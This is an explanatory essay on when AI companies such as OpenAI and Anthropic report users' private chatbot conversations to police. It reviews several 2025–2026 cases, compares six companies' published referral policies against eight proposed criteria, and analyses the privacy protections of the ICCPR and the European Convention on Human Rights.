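# Privacy and confidentiality of chatbot conversations as a limit on reporting threats to the police

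## What happens when a chatbot conversation looks like a threat?

A proactive referral is an AI company's report to the police or another public authority, made without being asked, about a user's private conversation with its chatbot. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, have made such reports. The term comes from *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the practice at six American AI companies.

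People use chatbots for searches and office work, but they also write about their worries, grudges and fears. Some write that they want to hurt themselves or someone else. Unlike the maker of a paper diary, a chatbot company stores what people write on its own servers, where its software and staff can read it. The company therefore has to decide what to do about messages that look dangerous.

The argument over that decision relies on a few cases from 2025 and 2026. The gravest is a mass shooting in Canada by a person whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned eight months earlier without telling the police. People who want companies to report more can cite that shooting, while those who want less reporting can cite the case of a man in France whom armed police arrested over a question he had typed to ChatGPT, and who turned out to have no weapon.

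### The five stages

In September 2026 officers in Bonita Springs, Florida, arrested a woman over messages she had allegedly written to Claude about attacking the Lee County sheriff's office with a gun. Cheon and colleagues divide the process in such cases into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use.

During the conversation, the only parties are the user and the company. The user shares thoughts, feelings and questions, the model replies, and the company keeps the record. The Lee County woman said she used Claude like a "diary", according to a statement by the sheriff that was reported by local journalists and cited in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). She apparently had no idea that Anthropic's employees could read what she wrote.

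In the next stage, detection, an automated system checks the conversation for signs of danger or breaches of the company's rules, and flags it if it finds any. The text has not left the company and no person has read it, but the purpose of processing the user's words has changed from answering her to assessing her. The system must also process harmless conversations to find the few dangerous ones.

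When a conversation is flagged, the company's staff read what the user wrote and decide what should happen to her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's minister for AI in a letter that reviewers ask whether the user broke the usage policies and whether the account warrants a referral to law enforcement. A company may therefore ban a user without reporting her to the police. In Lee County, a reviewer at Anthropic read the messages, and the company concluded that the threat was credible.

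At the referral stage, the company sends the police all or part of the conversation. It may add account information, which can link the conversation to a name and address. The company decides by its own criteria, within the law. The state then also has a copy, and the company has no say over what the police do with it.

Subsequent use begins when the police act on the text and pass it to prosecutors and courts. A report that a company made to prevent an attack can then be used to punish the writer. The Lee County woman faces a charge of making a written threat, a second-degree felony in Florida. Greater Belize Media's *Florida Woman Arrested After AI 'Diary' Chat Allegedly Threatened Sheriff's Office* (2026) still described the charge as pending on 8 October. No court has found that she committed a crime. According to the published accounts, her messages are themselves the alleged offence,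 whereas in many prosecutions a private message is evidence of some other offence, such as robbery or fraud.

Cheon and colleagues divide the process into so many steps because they build on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that people always share information within some context, and that each context has its own norms about where the information may go next. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to a bank. In this theory, a flow of information has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the condition on which it moves. A change in any of these makes a new flow, which needs its own justification. Each step that takes a message from the user to a courtroom, such as a scan, a glance by an employee or a call to the police, can look small on its own, but together they take the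 message far from the original conversation. So a company can be right to report a threat while a prosecutor still has to justify using the same text to punish the user.

Cheon and colleagues start from a disputable premise, that a company should use a conversation only to produce replies and must justify any other use. They acknowledge that they chose this baseline out of respect for privacy and did not derive it from what users expect. Someone who thinks that every user of a commercial service should expect safety checks would ask the company to justify less. Even Cheon and colleagues accept detection and review to prevent abuse, provided that the company discloses the scope and standards of these checks. They reserve their strict conditions for reporting to the state.

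### Privacy, confidentiality and privilege

Everyday speech treats these words as near synonyms, and much of the debate goes wrong because of it.

Privacy is about who gets to know something. A diary in a locked drawer is private even if nobody has promised to keep it secret, and a burglar who reads it invades the writer's privacy. Cheon and colleagues argue that a conversation with a chatbot is private in this sense because the user neither addresses it to a particular person nor posts it for others to read.

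Confidentiality is a duty of the person who hears a secret. A therapist who learns of a patient's drinking must not tell the patient's employer. The duty usually has exceptions for serious danger, so the therapist may be free to warn someone the patient threatens to kill. AI companies owe their users no professional duty of this kind.

Privilege, which is narrower still, keeps certain confidential communications out of legal proceedings even when they are relevant. For example, a court cannot ordinarily make a defence lawyer repeat what a client confessed. In *United States v. Heppner*, an American case from February 2026, an executive facing securities fraud charges had used Claude to write reports on his possible defences after receiving a grand jury subpoena, and later shared them with his lawyers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal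 district court in Manhattan, held that the reports were not covered by attorney-client privilege or by the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. This is one trial judge's ruling, but it is consistent with TechSpot's description of the general position, which is that chatbot conversations get almost none of the legal protection that covers talks with lawyers, doctors and therapists.

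A user can have a real privacy interest in a chatbot conversation even if no duty of confidentiality or privilege protects it. Deciding how to treat these conversations is hard partly because they resemble several older forms of communication, each with its own rules. People disclose dangerous thoughts to chatbots as they do in counselling, but no professional is listening. The provider stores private text, as with email, but no person is at the other end. Social media posts also sit on company servers, but people write them for an audience. Cheon and colleagues draw mainly on counselling and private messages, which are kept secret except when life is in danger. An advocate of wider reporting could instead compare chatbot conversations to posts, which platforms monitor and remove under their own rules.

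### Reports that companies volunteer and data that the state demands

Cheon and colleagues define a proactive referral as a company giving a state authority information from a private conversation between a user and an AI, without being asked to. The term excludes messages to a teenager's parents or to a contact the user chose in advance, because these mostly lead to care rather than an investigation. It also excludes reports that began with a public post or another user's tip.

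In compelled disclosure, the state uses a warrant, court order or subpoena to make the company hand over data. The Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant that required OpenAI to search for particular prompts and identify the unknown person who had typed them. Investigators in that case already knew of a crime and had some of the prompts. When a company makes a proactive referral, there may be no investigation until its own software flags a conversation as suspicious. No judge has reviewed the matter beforehand, and the user can learn the company's criteria only from what it chooses to publish.

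Reports that companies volunteer account for a small part of the chatbot evidence seen in court. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that a *Washington Post* review found chatbot logs cited in 12 cases over two years. In many of these cases, the logs came from a device that police had searched or from evidence exchanged in a civil suit. Company reports led to only a handful of the cases, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. The count is a minimum, because police and parties to civil cases don't have to present in court everything they obtain. It also excludes every referral that ended without a court case.

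### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*. Some of them read the messages as signs of real violence to come and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. Management declined, and the company banned the account instead.

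On 10 February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed eight people and wounded about 25. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police allege that the account's 18-year-old owner carried out the shooting and then killed herself. Because she is dead, no criminal trial will confirm the police account, but OpenAI also calls her the perpetrator.

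What OpenAI could have known is less clear. O'Leary wrote that the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" in the banned account, and that the account therefore did not meet the company's threshold at the time. Wilkins states that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. Both could be true if she planned it somewhere the reviewers did not look. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave that account to the police. O'Leary did not describe its contents. On the gaming platform Roblox, the attacker had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall.

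OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary told the minister that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. That is a significant concession, but it does not establish that a referral would have saved anyone. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and nobody can know how the police would have responded in the summer of 2025 to violent scenarios with no evident plan.

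### Strasbourg

In the French case, a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service. The FBI alerted the French authorities through Pharos, France's portal for reports of illegal online content, and on 3 April 2026 the RAID, a tactical unit of the French police, arrested him. Officers searched his home and found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. The Strasbourg prosecutor said that the man had a psychiatric history. After his time in custody, the man was hospitalized against his will.

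These facts come from Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*, a short news summary that credits the FBI with detecting the exchange but does not include how the FBI learned of it. A referral from OpenAI is the most likely explanation, because the company's stated policy is to escalate rare cases of serious and imminent danger, but this is an inference.

The report can't be dismissed as a false alarm, because a man with a psychiatric history had asked how to arm himself for a killing, and his hospital stay may mean that doctors saw a real need for treatment. Yet prosecutors were unwilling to pursue a case against him, and what he had typed led to an armed arrest, a search of his home and involuntary hospital care.

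### The ex-girlfriend in Palm Beach County

The strongest case for reporting comes from Florida. In May 2026 OpenAI sent the FBI an emergency disclosure about a 25-year-old former financial analyst, and the FBI passed it to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. Over about two months he had told ChatGPT that he would rape, kidnap and kill his ex-girlfriend. According to the arrest affidavit, quoted in CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), he called his plan a murder-suicide and wrote that he was tracking her schedule. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun.

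Unlike the man in Strasbourg, he was already acting against someone. Berrien reports in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* that after the woman blocked him, he bombarded her with sexually explicit messages from disposable numbers. Detectives compared the chat logs with anonymous messages she had kept and found details that pointed to him. The logs did not include ChatGPT's replies. A deputy who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than just an emotional outburst.

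On 13 August he pleaded guilty to three felonies: written threats to kill or injure, aggravated stalking, and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. According to court records cited in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), the judge withheld adjudication and imposed eight years of probation, two of them with an ankle monitor. In Florida, withholding adjudication means that the plea stands without a formal conviction. The victim had agreed to the deal.

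His plea settles that he threatened and stalked her, but not whether he would have killed her. His lawyer said that he owned no guns and had had a mental health episode. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, credits the report with preventing physical harm, which goes further than the court record. Still, the referral led the police to a man who was stalking a real woman, and the stalking would have justified their attention even if he had no guns.

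### The dilemma

The reviewer at the company has to decide using only the text and the account. She cannot tell whether there is a gun in the house, whether the user is already harassing the person he names, or whether writing the threat down relieves his urge to act on it. The Lee County messages are still hard to classify. The woman called them a diary, but she also allegedly mentioned acquiring a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), which relays a report by Tom's Hardware.

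The wording of a conversation also doesn't reliably distinguish dangerous people from harmless ones. Going by public descriptions, the man in Strasbourg, who had no weapon, wrote something closer to a plan than what OpenAI's reviewers saw in the account of the person who later killed eight people. A company whose threshold for reporting is low enough to catch that account will send the police to more people like the man in Strasbourg, but if it raises the threshold enough to exclude him, it will not report some people who mean what they write.

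## What have companies told users about when they report them?

Users can learn which messages a company might report to the police only from the documents the company publishes. OpenAI has described its practice in more detail than its competitors, and it has reworded its threshold for reporting since it first published one in August 2025.

### OpenAI's changing threshold

In its August 2025 notice about users in distress, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, a small team reviews their conversations. If the team finds an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer" the case to the police. OpenAI added that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Conversations about harming others are just as private, so OpenAI was in effect treating danger to others,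 but not danger to oneself, as a reason to override privacy.

The heise online article *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* pointed out that OpenAI's notice did not make clear whether the company scans every conversation or which country's police it would contact.

The next version appeared in O'Leary's letter to the Canadian minister in February 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing its "target, means, and timing". OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter. Cheon and colleagues observe that the change first appeared outside the company's policy documents.

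In April, OpenAI told users in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The previous August, it had written only that it "may" do so. OpenAI repeats that the user need not have stated a target, means or timing. If a user hasn't said when the violence would happen, reviewers must therefore judge whether it is imminent from the rest of the conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Cases that look serious go to a deeper investigation under "structured criteria". Cheon and colleagues did not find these criteria in any of the OpenAI documents they examined. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral to the police.

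The change of wording also matters because judging risk requires OpenAI's reviewers to make a prediction about the user. In June 2025 they had looked for planning, which a user writes down. Cheon and colleagues warn that the looser criteria may lead OpenAI to refer people for what they might do, although they accept that the change makes a missed attack less likely.

In another post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI did not change its threshold for referrals but added measures short of calling the police, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) and Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when recent chats show "warning signs", which OpenAI did not define, according to Bot Mutiny's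 *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

In the same post, OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. As Rijo notes, it did not break the number down by country, type of threat or outcome, and gave no figure for an earlier quarter. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the looser criteria have led to more referrals. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to publishing referral counts by country.

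OpenAI linked to two news stories to show that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Sending less text exposes less of a user's private life, but it may also withhold context that would help the user.

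The company applies a different test when the police contact it first. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) allows disclosure without legal process if it believes in good faith that there is "a danger of death or serious physical injury to a person". That person could be the user. So although OpenAI does not report cases of self-harm to the police unprompted, officers looking for a suicidal user could still ask for that user's conversations.

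Separate rules apply to child sexual abuse material, because American law requires providers to report it once they know of it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that repeated attempts to find such material in ChatGPT may be reported to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

### Eight conditions for a justified referral

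Judging what companies publish requires a standard for what they ought to publish. Cheon and colleagues base theirs on contextual integrity, asking what would justify each change in how information flows between the chat and the police.

Its answers draw on three sets of American rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm: HIPAA's health privacy rules, the emergency exceptions in the Stored Communications Act (which covers email and similar services), and California's rules for psychotherapists. The result is eight criteria. A referral that fails a "required" criterion cannot be justified. A company may depart from a "presumptive" criterion only under a narrow exception it has published in advance. A "recommended" criterion adds protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

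| Criterion | What it demands | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | The conversation reveals a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| 2. Imminence | The harm is about to happen | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | It is apparent which person, place or group is in danger | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgment | A human reviews the case and relies on facts in the conversation, and the company has published which facts decide | Required |
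| 5. Appropriate recipient | The police receive only cases of danger to others, while self-harm goes to crisis support or emergency services | Recommended |
| 6. Information minimisation | The company discloses what types of information it sends, and sends only what is necessary | Required |
| 7. Later use | The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself | Recommended (for the state) |
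| 8. Notice | The company publishes its criteria and procedures, and tells the user about the referral once the danger has passed | Publication required, later notification recommended |

The strength of each criterion depends partly on how far the three sets of rules agree. All three require serious harm, so severity is required, but only the Californian rules require an identifiable victim, so that criterion is presumptive. Cheon and colleagues depart from this method where they think it gives a bad answer. All three sets of rules require some form of imminence, but the researchers make it presumptive because a strict rule would miss a user who has bought a gun for an attack but not yet picked a date. They also require a human reviewer, although none of the three sets of rules does. These judgments are defensible, but someone who gave more weight to missed attacks could set the strengths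 differently.

Under these criteria, the company should not refer a user to the police if he writes in anger that he wants to kill "them" but shows no means or preparation, though it can point him to counselling. It should refer a user who writes that he will stab a named person tonight with a knife he owns. Under the narrow exception, it may refer the user with the gun and no date if a human has confirmed from the surrounding conversation that he intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. If someone threatens to kill his family and then himself, the company should assess whether the danger to his family warrants a police referral and direct the suicide risk to crisis support.

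Under these criteria, the Tumbler Ridge account probably did not warrant a report to the police in June 2025. The exception requires concrete preparations, such as buying a weapon or scouting a location, and OpenAI has described neither in that account. Yet O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account today. If the public description is complete, OpenAI now refers accounts with less evidence of preparation than the study's criteria require, and someone who thinks this account plainly should have gone to the police has a reason to reject the study's threshold.

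### Two OpenAI documents, two answers

Cheon and colleagues then compared the criteria with 27 public documents that they collected between 9 and 12 October 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok. US law allows but does not require these companies to make emergency disclosures, so the researchers attribute differences between the policies to the companies' own choices.

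OpenAI's April 2026 safety notice and its US privacy policy, updated in September 2026, are inconsistent about when it may report users. Suppose that a user tells ChatGPT how he plans to hide income from the tax office. If he has read the safety notice, he will conclude that OpenAI would not report him, because he threatens nobody. But the privacy policy lets OpenAI share data about his use of ChatGPT with government authorities on much wider grounds, including to protect its own "rights or property" or if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that he has violated its terms or the law. Under that wording, OpenAI could report him as long as the disclosure itself was lawful.

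OpenAI does not state which document governs. A lawyer could argue that the safety notice prevails because it is specifically about referrals, or that the privacy policy prevails because it is newer. The study's evaluators first treated the broad provisions as the scope that the companies had kept for themselves. They judged the affected items again after the authors adopted the principle that a provision specifically about referrals takes precedence.

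If the specific provisions govern, OpenAI is the only company that limits referrals to dangers to life or physical safety and the only one that requires the danger to be imminent, and Microsoft is the only one that limits how much information it sends. If the general provisions govern, no company sets any of these limits.

On either reading, no company requires that the target be identifiable, discloses which facts lead to a referral, or promises to tell the user afterwards. Only OpenAI discloses how a case moves from detection to referral, that humans decide whether to refer it, and that the company does not refer self-harm cases to the police.

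Three of the study's authors made these judgments independently, each filling in 48 cells: eight questions for each of six companies. All three agreed on 40 cells at first and on 41 after a second look, and they settled the rest by majority. Because they worked from the same guidelines, this high agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are right. Agreement was weakest where the policies are vaguest. On information minimisation, the three were unanimous for only three of the six companies.

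### The other five companies

Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". Its consumer terms go further and reserve a right to report users "at our sole discretion". Neither document requires the harm to be imminent or a human to make the decision. A human reviewer did read the messages in the Lee County case, so Anthropic's practice can be more careful than its published terms. Anthropic's policy on government requests does mention "imminent physical harm or death", but Cheon and colleagues read that passage as applying only when the authorities have asked. Anthropic had scheduled a new usage policy for 12 November. Cheon and colleagues read it in advance and found that it mentions detection and monitoring but sets no conditions for reports to outsiders.

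Microsoft explains what it gives governments "absent a formal legal request". It discloses "limited information" to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, and it may also report a crime against itself, an employee or a customer. This policy covers the company as a whole, and nothing in it shows that it applies to Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. If it doesn't, Copilot users have only Microsoft's general privacy statement, which allows the company to disclose content such as emails and stored files to protect people's safety or its own property.

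Meta lists seven situations in which it shares information with the police and others, including emergencies, fraud prevention and the investigation of suspicious activity. It says it may contact law enforcement "based on our assessment", but does not specify who makes the assessment. In its terms for AI products, Meta states that a human may review conversations, without promising that a human decides whether to contact law enforcement.

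Google and xAI tell users the least about when they report them. Google may share personal information outside the company to protect the "rights, property or safety" of itself, its users or the public. It gives examples of emergencies, such as bomb threats and school shootings, but under a heading about requests from the authorities. xAI may disclose what users type to protect the personal safety of "any person", but does not say to whom or who decides. xAI updated its privacy policy on 11 October, during the study, but did not change the relevant provisions. People who use Grok inside the social network X come under X's policies, which the study did not cover.

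The study examines what all six companies tell users about reporting, not what the companies actually do. A company might ignore a precise policy, or report users rarely and carefully under a vague one.

### Why companies keep their discretion

Cheon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the vagueness. A company cannot list every danger in advance, narrow criteria may miss a real attack, and a firm that has promised little can more easily avoid liability. The first two are serious reasons, especially after Tumbler Ridge. Cheon and colleagues reply that the company is the one taking the conversation out of its original setting, so it should bear the consequences of an unclear boundary. This follows from the protective baseline they chose and will not persuade someone who rejects it.

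If companies publish the facts that decide whether they report a user, would-be attackers might also learn what to leave out. For example, an attacker who knows that reviewers look for a weapon and a date can avoid mentioning either. The study's proposal only partly addresses this risk, since companies would withhold the detection algorithm but still disclose the deciding facts.

OpenAI and Meta give users more detail about alerts to families and friends than about reports to the police, which can have graver consequences. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that warns a contact chosen by the user about a risk of self-harm. It explained that trained staff review every warning, that they try to do so within an hour, and that the contact receives no transcript. Meta has promised human review before it alerts a teenager's parents.

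Every company in the study except xAI promises to tell users, with exceptions, when a government asks for their data, and Google and Meta also promise delayed notice once an emergency is over. None promises to tell users about referrals it makes on its own initiative. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies tell the user after the danger has passed, unless that would obstruct an investigation or create a new risk. They also propose resolving the conflict between the documents by adding a sentence to the privacy policy stating that referrals of conversations follow the safety notice.

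## Do the human rights treaties protect what a person tells a chatbot, and against whom?

A company can change its privacy policy at any time, so a user who wants a firmer limit on referrals to the police has to rely on the law. The broadest rules are in two human rights treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a UN treaty that the United States, Canada and France have all joined. The European Convention on Human Rights binds France and 45 other European states, but not the US or Canada. Both treaties protect privacy and correspondence, which very probably includes text typed to a chatbot. It is harder to apply them to the first people who read a flagged conversation, because the treaties bind governments and those people work for a company.

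### Article 17 of the UN Covenant

Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence. In human rights law, an interference is any act that affects a protected right. It must be justified, but it is not necessarily a violation.

The standard interpretation of "unlawful" and "arbitrary" comes from *General Comment 16* (1988) by the Human Rights Committee, the group of independent experts that monitors the Covenant. The Committee considers an interference unlawful if no law provides for it, or if the law providing for it conflicts with the Covenant's aims. An interference that a law allows can still be arbitrary, because it must also be reasonable in the particular circumstances. For example, if a parliament passed a statute letting the police read every citizen's chats, the interference would still be arbitrary.

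The Committee also said that legislation must describe in detail when the state may interfere, and that the authority designated by law must decide each case individually. Although the Committee was writing about the databanks of the 1980s, some of its demands fit a chatbot company well. The law must regulate how private as well as public bodies gather and hold personal information on computers. States must keep that information from people the law does not authorise to receive it. Everyone should be able to find out what a body stores about them and why.

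Article 17 does not mention necessity or proportionality. In *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights noted that, unlike the Covenant's article on freedom of expression, Article 17 has no clause stating when governments may limit the right. The High Commissioner looked for guidance in texts including the Siracusa Principles, a set of expert rules from 1984 on limiting Covenant rights. The Human Rights Committee had already held in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), a case about Tasmania's criminal ban on sex between men, that to be reasonable, an interference must be proportionate to its aim and necessary in the given case.

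UN bodies therefore now ask for a legal basis, a legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. A government could object that states never agreed to necessity or proportionality in the text of Article 17, and that general comments are authoritative but not binding. The drafting gives this objection some force, but it matters less in Europe, where the Convention itself requires necessity.

### The Article 8 test

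Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides complaints against the member states. Its registry's *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), which does not bind the judges, describes the order of the Court's reasoning.

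An applicant must first show the Court that the complaint concerns at least one of the four protected interests. The Court then asks whether a public authority interfered with that interest or, if a private person caused the harm, whether the state did enough to prevent or remedy it.

An interference must next be "in accordance with the law", and a statute that merely permits it is not enough. People must be able to find the law and foresee how it works, and it must make clear how much discretion officials have. With secret surveillance, suspects need not be able to predict when the police will listen, but the public must be able to learn from the law under what conditions the police may do so. In *Vukota-Bojić v. Switzerland* (2016), an insurance company had put a woman under surveillance after an accident. Switzerland lost because the Swiss provisions behind the surveillance were not clear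 or precise enough.

The interference must also pursue an aim listed in Article 8, such as national security, public safety, the prevention of crime or the protection of other people's rights. Preventing a murder fits several of these aims, so a government that acted on a threat to kill would rarely fail this requirement.

Most disputes depend on whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society". The Court asks whether it met a pressing social need, whether the authorities' reasons were relevant and sufficient, and whether the measure was proportionate to its aim. Governments get some room for judgment, which the Court calls the margin of appreciation. The margin narrows when a particularly important part of someone's existence or identity is at stake, and often widens when a state must balance competing rights. Both considerations apply to a report of a murder threat typed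 to a chatbot, since the text may be very intimate and another person's life may depend on the report. The Court also looks at how the authorities reached their decision, including whether they weighed the interests on each side.

### Is a chat with a machine "correspondence"?

In ordinary language, correspondence needs two people. The Human Rights Committee wrote that letters should reach the addressee without anyone else opening them, but it is hard to say who the addressee of a ChatGPT prompt is. One answer is OpenAI. That supports the case for reporting, because a person who receives a threatening letter may normally take it to the police.

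The European case law, however, extends well beyond letters. According to Hirvelä and Heikkilä's *Right to Respect for Private and Family Life, Home and Correspondence* (2022), a guide to the Article 8 cases, "correspondence" covers emails, use of the internet and data stored on computer servers. Internet use is the most helpful of these for a chatbot user, because someone who looks up a disease online is exchanging data with a machine, and no human need be at the other end. In *Copland v. United Kingdom* (2007), the Court applied Article 8 to a college's monitoring of an employee's internet use as well as her emails and telephone calls. It would be odd to protect the list of websites a person visits to read about an illness but not what she types to a chatbot about it.

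A user would not need to win this argument, because Article 8 separately protects private life and one interest is enough. The Court reads private life broadly and has long treated a state's storage of information about a person's private life as an interference. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and grudges, which is the kind of information those cases concern.

One remaining doubt is whether Article 8 protects a message whose content is itself reprehensible. In the Finnish case discussed below, the Court left open whether Article 8 could protect the act of posting a sexual advertisement in a child's name. But that advertisement was public, and the Court affirmed in the same judgment that offenders can rely on the Convention's guarantees during an investigation. Article 8 probably covers a private message about wanting to kill someone, with the content considered when a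 court decides whether an interference was necessary.

The other doubt is whether the treaties protect users who have accepted terms that let the company read their chats. *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) gives a partial answer. According to vLex's *European Court Of Human Rights Holds That Monitoring Of Employee's Personal Messages*, a heating company asked a sales engineer to set up a Yahoo Messenger account for client enquiries, then monitored the account, found personal messages and dismissed him. The employer had banned personal use of its equipment, but the Court's Grand Chamber, its highest formation, still found a breach of Article 8 because an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero. By the same reasoning, terms of service should not be able to reduce a chatbot user's privacy to zero. The analogy is imperfect, since an employee depends on the employer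 for a living, while a chatbot user can switch to another product or a notebook.

The law professor Theodore Christakis argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) that a chatbot conversation is legally an ordinary record, protected by the provider's choices about retention and the user's own habits rather than by a legal right. He relies mainly on American law, and the claim is too strong for Europe, where Article 8 protects emails from the state even though they are ordinary records too.

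### When the state answers for a company's report

OpenAI and Anthropic are not parties to either treaty. If one of them sends a conversation to the police on its own initiative, that alone does not breach either treaty, and the user can bring a case before the Court in Strasbourg only against a government, not the company.

The state is responsible for what a company does at its prompting or on its behalf. In *M.M. v. Netherlands* (2003), Dutch police suggested that a woman record her telephone calls with a lawyer whom she accused of sexual misconduct. Although she made the recordings herself, the Court found an interference by a public authority because the police had made a crucial contribution. By the same logic, the state would be responsible if a company watched a particular user at the request of the police. Switzerland was also responsible for the insurer's acts in *Vukota-Bojić*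 because the insurer was carrying out the country's public accident insurance scheme.

It is harder to tell whether political pressure makes a government responsible for a company's reporting. A user who blamed a government for OpenAI's looser criteria for reporting users to the police would have to show that officials did more than ask questions and express displeasure. The state's role would be clear if a statute required the reports.

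The state also answers for what it does after a voluntary report arrives. When police officers read the conversation, put it in a file or use it to find the writer, a public authority is handling private information. The Court took a comparable approach to foreign intelligence in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), where it found that the interference lay in the British authorities' request for intercepted material and in their receipt, storage, examination and use of it. Police who receive a chat unasked have made no request, but storing, examining and using it are the same acts.

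A government can also breach the treaties by doing too little to stop private parties from intruding on privacy. The Human Rights Committee reads Article 17 as protecting people from interference by companies and individuals as well as officials, and expects states to prohibit such interference by law. The European Court calls these duties to act positive obligations. Romania lost *Bărbulescu* because its courts had not adequately protected the engineer from his private employer.

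The Grand Chamber said that national courts reviewing an employer's monitoring of messages should ask whether the employee had notice, how far the monitoring went, what reasons justified it, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what the consequences were and what safeguards existed. Chatbot companies would do better on some of these points than on others. They have serious reasons for looking for threats, and they publish some notice. But automated checks must process harmless conversations too, the consequences can include arrest, and none of the six companies in the study by Cheon and colleagues promises to tell users about a referral.

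States still have a good deal of choice in how they protect people from one another. For less serious intrusions, a civil claim for damages may be enough. In *M.P. v. Portugal*, a wife complained that the authorities had not punished her husband for accessing her private correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation, because the national authorities had weighed the competing interests properly and she had waived her civil claims.

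These cases suggest that a European user would probably lose a complaint that the state had let a company report a credible threat to kill. A better complaint would be that national law let companies send the police anything they liked, including conversations about tax evasion or drug use, and gave the user no remedy. Much then depends on data protection law, the main framework European states have set up for private companies.

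American users have fewer ways to enforce these rights. The US has ratified the Covenant, but it declared that the main articles have no direct effect in American courts, and it has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints to the Committee. It has also long maintained that the Covenant does not protect people outside American territory. On that view, the Covenant does not protect someone in France or Brazil whose chats the FBI receives. *Informational Privacy in the Digital Age*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), proposed that a state be responsible wherever it controls communications or the infrastructure that carries them. This rule would cover a foreigner's data held by an American agency, but it comes from a campaign for a new general comment and is not settled law.

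### *K.U. v. Finland* and the limits of confidentiality

Article 8 can also require a state to override confidentiality. In March 1999 someone placed an advertisement on a Finnish dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. It gave his age, a description of his body, a telephone number with one wrong digit and a link to a page with his picture. It claimed he wanted an intimate relationship with a boy of his age or older. The boy found out about the advertisement when a man emailed him offering to meet.

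His father asked the police to identify whoever had placed the advertisement. The internet provider refused to name the person behind the IP address, citing the confidentiality of telecommunications. The police went to court and lost, because Finnish law allowed such disclosure only for certain offences and malicious misrepresentation was not among them. The police used an email address to identify the man who had answered the advertisement, but they never found out who had placed it.

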